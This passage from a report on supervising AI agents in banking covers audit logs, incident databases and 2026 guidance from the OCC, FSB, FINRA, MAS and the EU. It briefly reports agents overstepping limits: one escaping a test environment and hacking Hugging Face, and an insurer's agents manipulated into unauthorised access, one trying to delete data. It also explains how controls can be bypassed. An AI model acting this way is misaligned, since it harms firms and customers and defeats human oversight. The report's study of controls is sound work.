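This matters in lending because US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants accurate, specific reasons. Guda and colleagues fixed it by attaching a case identifier to every action. If each case produces 20 log entries and the system handles 100 cases a day, the log will hold about 2.2 million entries after three years. The identifier lets an auditor pull out the 20 entries for a given case instead of guessing from times and names. Adding it meant changing and retesting every tool the agents used, so including it from the start takes much less work.

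For each policy the agents consulted, the system also recorded the document, its exact version and the time. The payment-disputes agent from the earlier examples would need a similar record:

| Record | What it would show after a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Case identifier on every entry | Which look-ups and payments belonged to this dispute |
| Inputs | What the customer claimed and what transaction data the agent received |
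| Versions of the refund policy, instructions and model | Whether the manager's new line or a provider's update was already in use |
| Actions in order, with their results | Whether the agent looked up the transaction before it paid |
| Decision and reasons | Which facts the refund depended on |
| Human approvals | Who could have stopped it |

The five rules that Guda and colleagues propose do not mention the agent's instructions or the model's version. A bank should add both.

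Their design numbers the entries within each case, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. Before a decision becomes final, a program checks that the record is complete, that the agent used only permitted tools and an approved policy, and that no personal details reached the model. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person. They prove that a case passes exactly when it satisfies all five of their rules.

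The proof depends on demanding assumptions. Every action has to go through the step that logs it. If a developer writes a script that calls a tool directly, the action is not logged, but the record still looks complete. Guda and colleagues consider this the main practical weakness. The check also relies on the permissions and policies given to the system. The outdated policy was still marked as approved, so the check could have accepted every needless identity check.

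A complete record can also describe a wrong decision. It lets people find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

The design logs a hash of the data that tools receive and return, which is a short code calculated from that data. A hash can prove that a saved copy has not changed, but nobody can recover the data from it. The bank must therefore store the inputs themselves securely for as long as a customer might bring a complaint.

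When the agent belongs to the customer, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Speakers discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber $200, for example, the request is in a conversation that the AI company may hold. Unless the bank and the AI company can match their records, neither can establish whether the customer, the agent or the bank changed the amount.

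### What the incident record leaves out

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports that people submit, mostly news articles. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan the news. Both are useful for learning how systems fail, but an incident is unlikely to appear in either unless a journalist hears about it and finds it interesting. Lemkin had a large online following, and a Replit user without one might have had the same problem and attracted no attention.

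Bank supervisors learn about some failures that the press does not, but US examination reports are confidential and banks generally may not publish them. A regulator may therefore know that several banks have had the same fault while each bank thinks it is the only one. Makers of driverless cars, by contrast, have to report their crashes.

Near misses are even harder to find. In Voroshilov's experiment, a final check stopped an agent from sending forbidden emails. A real firm would probably record this in a log that nobody outside the firm sees. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976 from pilots and others, who get some protection from penalties in return. Finance does not appear to have a similar system for AI agents.

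The biggest gap, like the missing mileage in the crash data, is the number of actions agents take. The number of published incidents is roughly

agent actions × share that do harm × share someone notices × share someone publishes.

If people used agents four times as much in a year and each action became half as risky, published incidents could therefore still double. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because one entry could cover a single account or thousands. Readers can't tell from the Axios report on agents in bank accounts how many accounts it covers.

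| Rate that nobody can infer from the public record | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Serious mistakes per million actions | Total actions, and mistakes nobody noticed |
| Whether agents are becoming safer | Growth in use and in press coverage |
| Whether banks' agents are safer than other firms' | Incidents that supervisors keep confidential |
| Typical detection delay | Faults that nobody has found yet |
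| Share of mistakes that human reviewers stop | Near misses |
| Share of losses that customers bear | Complaints that banks settle privately |

A bank can estimate the first of these rates for its own agents. Suppose it has people carefully check 3,000 randomly chosen actions and they find no serious mistakes. If the reviewers would recognise every mistake, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If they would recognise only 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment did, that upper limit rises to about one in 390.

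## Guidance for AI agents in finance in 2026

US and international regulators published guidance on AI agents in 2026, but none of it requires a bank to check a particular number of an agent's actions or to check them at set intervals. The EU has binding rules for AI that scores borrowers, but they do not apply yet.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November, describes the controls a bank might put on an AI agent. The title's term comes from a September 2026 executive order, and the OCC uses it for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A ten-year-old program that scores loan applicants could therefore count as super intelligence, but the framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 left out in April.

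The OCC's framework is not binding on banks. The OCC wrote it for its own examiners and does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The wording is also cautious, in that controls "could increase" with the consequences of a failure and a bank "may" do certain documentation or testing. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a wrong payment by an agent is still an operational loss and a bad loan is still a credit loss.

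Federal rules, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, bar OCC examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance. Examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct, but to criticise a bank they must identify a specific practice that could damage the bank, harm consumers or break the law. The framework will probably affect banks mostly before an examination, because they now know what examiners may ask. Morrison Foerster tells clients that the framework gives some insight into what examiners may consider.

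The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. This is human-in-the-loop control, though the OCC does not report how many errors the human found.

### How the OCC sorts uses by risk

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A bank might start by writing down what an agent may and may not be used for, who may use it, which systems it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. For the payment-disputes agent, the document might prohibit closing accounts and require a person to suspend the agent once the day's refunds pass a set total.

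The bank can then classify the use. Morrison Foerster lists the factors the OCC suggests:

- the consequence of a decision and whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- the agent's autonomy, its permissions and the other systems that depend on it
- the sensitivity of the data, the origin of the model and how well people can explain its output

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, which banks don't have to adopt. It suggests basing the tiers on potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how much power to act the bank has handed over), more than on technical sophistication.

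The classification helps to decide whether a person should be in the loop, approving each action, or on the loop, monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. The choice depends on the consequences of the agent's actions, how autonomous it is, how easily its actions can be reversed, and the volume of work, which can be too high for a person to approve every action.

### One model, two uses

Suppose a bank rents a language model for two jobs. The model drafts replies to customers' questions about payments, and staff edit each draft before sending it. An agent built on the same model also reads business customers' invoices and starts the payments. Each job produces 2,000 outputs a day, and the model gets one in a thousand wrong.

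| | Drafting replies | Starting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | A customer may get wrong information | $1,500 goes to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct the draft or write again | The bank recovers 60% of the money |
| Autonomy | A person sends every reply | The agent acts alone |
| Permissions | Reads payment records | Moves money |
| Average cost of a mistake | $25 | $600 |
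| Average cost per day | $50 | $1,200 |

Both jobs use the same model, with the same error rate, but the payments job costs 24 times as much a day. If a monthly review is right for the drafting job, then by the interval formula the payments job needs one about every six days.

The bank can change the classification without modifying the model. If it held each payment for an hour and customers cancelled half of the wrong ones in that time, the cost would fall to $600 a day.

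Average losses don't show how bad a single day could be. If a fault sent every payment to the wrong account, the agent would misdirect $3 million in a day and the bank would lose $1.2 million of it. Morrison Foerster's summary of the monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

A cap on the day's total payments would not help much here, because $3 million is also the normal total. The bank would do better to cap payments to accounts that a customer has never paid before. If those are normally 5% of payments, or $150,000 a day, a cap of $200,000 would rarely interfere with ordinary business. It would stop the faulty agent after 133 payments and limit the loss to about $80,000. The cap would not catch a wrong amount sent to a familiar supplier, so the bank would need another check for that.

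The OCC suggests assessing each use before launch and again after a material change. This matters most for a bank that first uses a tool for drafting and later lets it pay invoices. The model is the same, so reviewers who look only at the model could easily conclude that the earlier approval still holds.

### Monitoring, testing and owners

Under the framework, a bank may set its metrics, limits and escalation rules according to how serious a failure would be, how autonomous the agent is, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. How often the bank checks its models may also depend on the consequences, the rate of change and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models. A bank whose provider releases a new version every month therefore has a good reason to test monthly. The OCC does not require a minimum frequency or a particular measure of drift.

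For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also rehearse how staff would detect a failure, suspend the agent, keep the business running and put things right for customers. The OCC includes outside agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels, so a bank could rehearse its response if thousands of customers' AI assistants began making strange transfers.

The board and senior managers may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use, and keep a complete inventory. The OCC suggests that internal reports cover incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation paid to customers. The framework does not require banks to tell the regulator about an agent's mistakes, although existing laws and contracts may require notice.

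In April, the US agencies promised to issue a request for information on AI. Pleune and Kong (2026), of the consultancy Protiviti, described it in May as forthcoming, and it was still only planned in July. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

### The Financial Stability Board's final report

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft set of practices in June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve practices. Four concern how the whole firm is run, and eight concern individual uses of AI, from choosing a model to managing suppliers.

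The practices in the FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), are voluntary. The draft calls them a "menu" and lets small firms, and firms with low-risk uses, adopt only the relevant ones. It also says that following them does not exempt a firm from local law.

Under the draft's practice on performance, firms should test, assess and monitor their AI regularly. The effort should match the materiality and risk of each use, both of which the firm should assess at the start and again later. Human oversight should suit the system's risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Like the OCC's framework, the draft doesn't specify how often "regularly" means, and none of its twelve practices sets a limit for drift.

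The FSB strengthened its text on agents after the consultation. In the final report, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks agents bring. It also added material on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

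In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that The Express Tribune connects with policymakers' growing concern. Orrick (2026) notes that the practices in the FSB's June draft were not meant to address the risks of frontier models, though some would help firms respond to them.

### Why the FSB stopped comparing agents with employees

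The June draft recommended that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final report dropped this recommendation, according to The Express Tribune, and instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways.

The comparison with a new clerk had some merit, because an agent should also have a manager, a spending limit and access to only some of the files. But a clerk can earn trust through months of good work, while an agent's good record no longer applies if the provider replaces the model, which can happen overnight. Copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake at once, whereas clerks tend to make different ones.

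A case study in the final report supports the change. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. An employee who attempted this would face a disciplinary hearing, but the useful response to an agent is to remove its access, as Replit did when it separated its test databases from live ones.

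### Choosing the triggers

The invoice-paying agent shows how much review work "risk-based triggers" can create. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments a day, and the bank requires approval for those above $10,000, which are 2% of the total, and for the first payment to any new account, which is another 5%. At three minutes each, the 140 daily approvals would take seven hours, or one full-time reviewer. Lowering the threshold to $2,000 might raise the share of payments above it from 2% to 20%, which would mean 500 approvals and 25 hours of work a day.

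A bank therefore has to decide how many reviewers to pay for when it chooses its triggers. If it sets the lower threshold and keeps one reviewer, that person has about 50 seconds for each payment.

A threshold on single payments also misses split payments. An agent that pays a $12,000 invoice in two $6,000 instalments never reaches the limit, whether or not anyone intended to avoid it. The trigger should therefore count everything paid to the same account over several days. Even then, a trigger responds only to features that software can recognise. If the agent misreads $900 as $9,000 on an invoice from a regular supplier, neither rule will send the payment to a person.

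### FINRA's report for brokers

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns brokers that an AI agent may act without human approval or beyond its intended authority, and that its many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. A general-purpose agent may also lack the knowledge needed for specialised financial work.

FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring which systems an agent can access, deciding where a person should be in the loop, recording the agent's actions and restricting what it may do. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when. A broker that followed this advice would have much of the record needed to tell whether a problem came from its own mistake or from a provider's update.

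The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's ordinary rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. For example, a firm must report significant breaches of securities rules within 30 days of concluding that they occurred. It might therefore have to report that an agent sent misleading investment advice to thousands of clients, but not that an agent's behaviour drifted for months without breaking a rule.

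### Singapore's three measures of risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover agents as well as older models, and firms would have a year to adapt once the guidelines were final. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, the complexity of the technology and the firm's reliance on it.

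MAS and the OCC differ in how they treat complexity. As an example, a bank might score two systems from one to three on impact, reliance and complexity. A simple rules-based agent that can move money would get three, three and one, while a sophisticated model that only drafts letters would get one, one and three. If the bank added the scores, which MAS did not ask it to do, the payments agent would total seven and the drafting tool five. Without complexity, the totals would be six and two.

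The OCC's approach ties oversight less closely to complexity, which seems right if the aim is to decide which systems need the most oversight. But complexity affects how well oversight works. A reviewer can read the rules of a simple agent and predict what it will do, whereas a language model has to be tested, and the tests may miss things. It makes sense to use consequence and autonomy to decide how much oversight a system needs, and complexity to judge how far to trust the results of that oversight.

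### The EU's duties for credit scoring

The EU AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The duties would cover an agent that scores loan applicants, but probably not the payment-disputes agent.

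A bank that uses such a system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The system's design must let them override or stop it and help them stay aware of automation bias. The bank must also monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. A firm that deleted its logs after 30 days, as in the earlier example, would break the law.

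The Act sets no interval for human review and no threshold for drift, but it requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. A bank can compare its own results with the declared figures, much as a hospital could have done with Epic's published figures. Providers can also describe future changes in advance, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment, which is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

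Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A deployer that finds one must tell the provider and the authorities immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending could qualify even without physical harm. But the 15 days might never begin if nobody notices the incident, which could happen in a case like Earnest's, where the lender had allegedly never tested for unfair results.

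### What the five documents require

| | Review frequency | Drift measure or limit | Who must be named | Incident reports | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | None required; may depend on the use | None required | Nobody; banks may name executives and owners | No new duty | None; written for examiners |
| FSB practices | "Regular", no number | None | No particular post; responsibilities should be clear | None in the 12 practices | Voluntary |
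| FINRA report | No number for agents | None | Nobody for agents; existing rules require qualified supervisors | Existing duty for significant breaches, 30 days | Report not binding; FINRA's rules are |
| Singapore's proposal | No number; depends on risk | None | Board and senior management responsible | No new duty; a separate rule gives one hour for severe IT incidents | Not law, but MAS may consider it when judging a firm |
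| EU AI Act, credit scoring | No number | None set; provider declares accuracy | Competent people with authority to oversee | Usually 15 days | Binding from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

No document in the table sets a maximum interval between reviews or a threshold at which a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger action. Only the EU has a reporting duty written for AI. None of the five requires a firm to name one executive as answerable for an agent, though the UK's senior managers regime comes closer to doing so.

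### The case for leaving out the numbers

When the OCC (2026) announced SR 26-2 in April, it presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The November framework follows the same approach. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it often. In the UK, the FCA has made a similar argument about the speed of change.

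The example of the two jobs supports this. A compulsory monthly review would suit the drafting job exactly. For the payments job, a month between reviews would be five times too long, and the combined cost of reviews and harm would be about 2.6 times the minimum. A rule that suited the payments job would make the bank review the drafting job every six days for little benefit.

Discouraging AI also has a downside, because a firm without it may be worse at detecting fraud, as the FSB points out. Banks have so far been more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for back-office work, which gives regulators some time to learn before they set any figures.

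Voluntary guidance can still change what firms do. The law firm Skadden expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors in many countries, and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with those practices (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain were among those that responded to the draft (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed the consultation (GFMA, 2026). The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation.

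### The case against

The American Banker contributor who criticised SR 26-2 for not addressing agents also cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the starting number of lawsuits must have been small, and many of the lawsuits may not involve banks. The insurance gaps are a better reason for concern, because a bank may have to cover the losses from an agent's mistakes itself.

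More seriously, an examiner can hardly show that a bank has fallen short of a standard that contains no numbers. Suppose the bank in the example reviews its payments agent every six months and calls this proportionate. Its combined cost, by the formula, is about 15 times the minimum. But nothing in the OCC's framework makes six months too long, and the examiner would probably have to object before anything had gone wrong. The bank has an incentive to wait, because reviews cost money now and the harm may never come or may fall on customers.

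Some financial rules set numerical limits. EU trading firms must generate an alert within five seconds, and US banks must report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. These rules work because alerts and reports are easy to time. An agent's error rate is harder to measure, and neither a single error limit nor a single review interval would make sense for every agent.

Regulators could instead require each bank to set and record its own figures for how often it reviews an agent, what change would make it act, how long it expects a harmful change to go unnoticed and what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. This would keep most of the flexibility that supporters want. It is close to what the EU already asks of providers, who choose their own measures of accuracy but have to declare the result. Banks might record generous figures to protect themselves, but the bank with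 the six-month interval would have to explain why it chose six months, and after an incident the examiner could compare the bank's predicted detection delay with the actual one.
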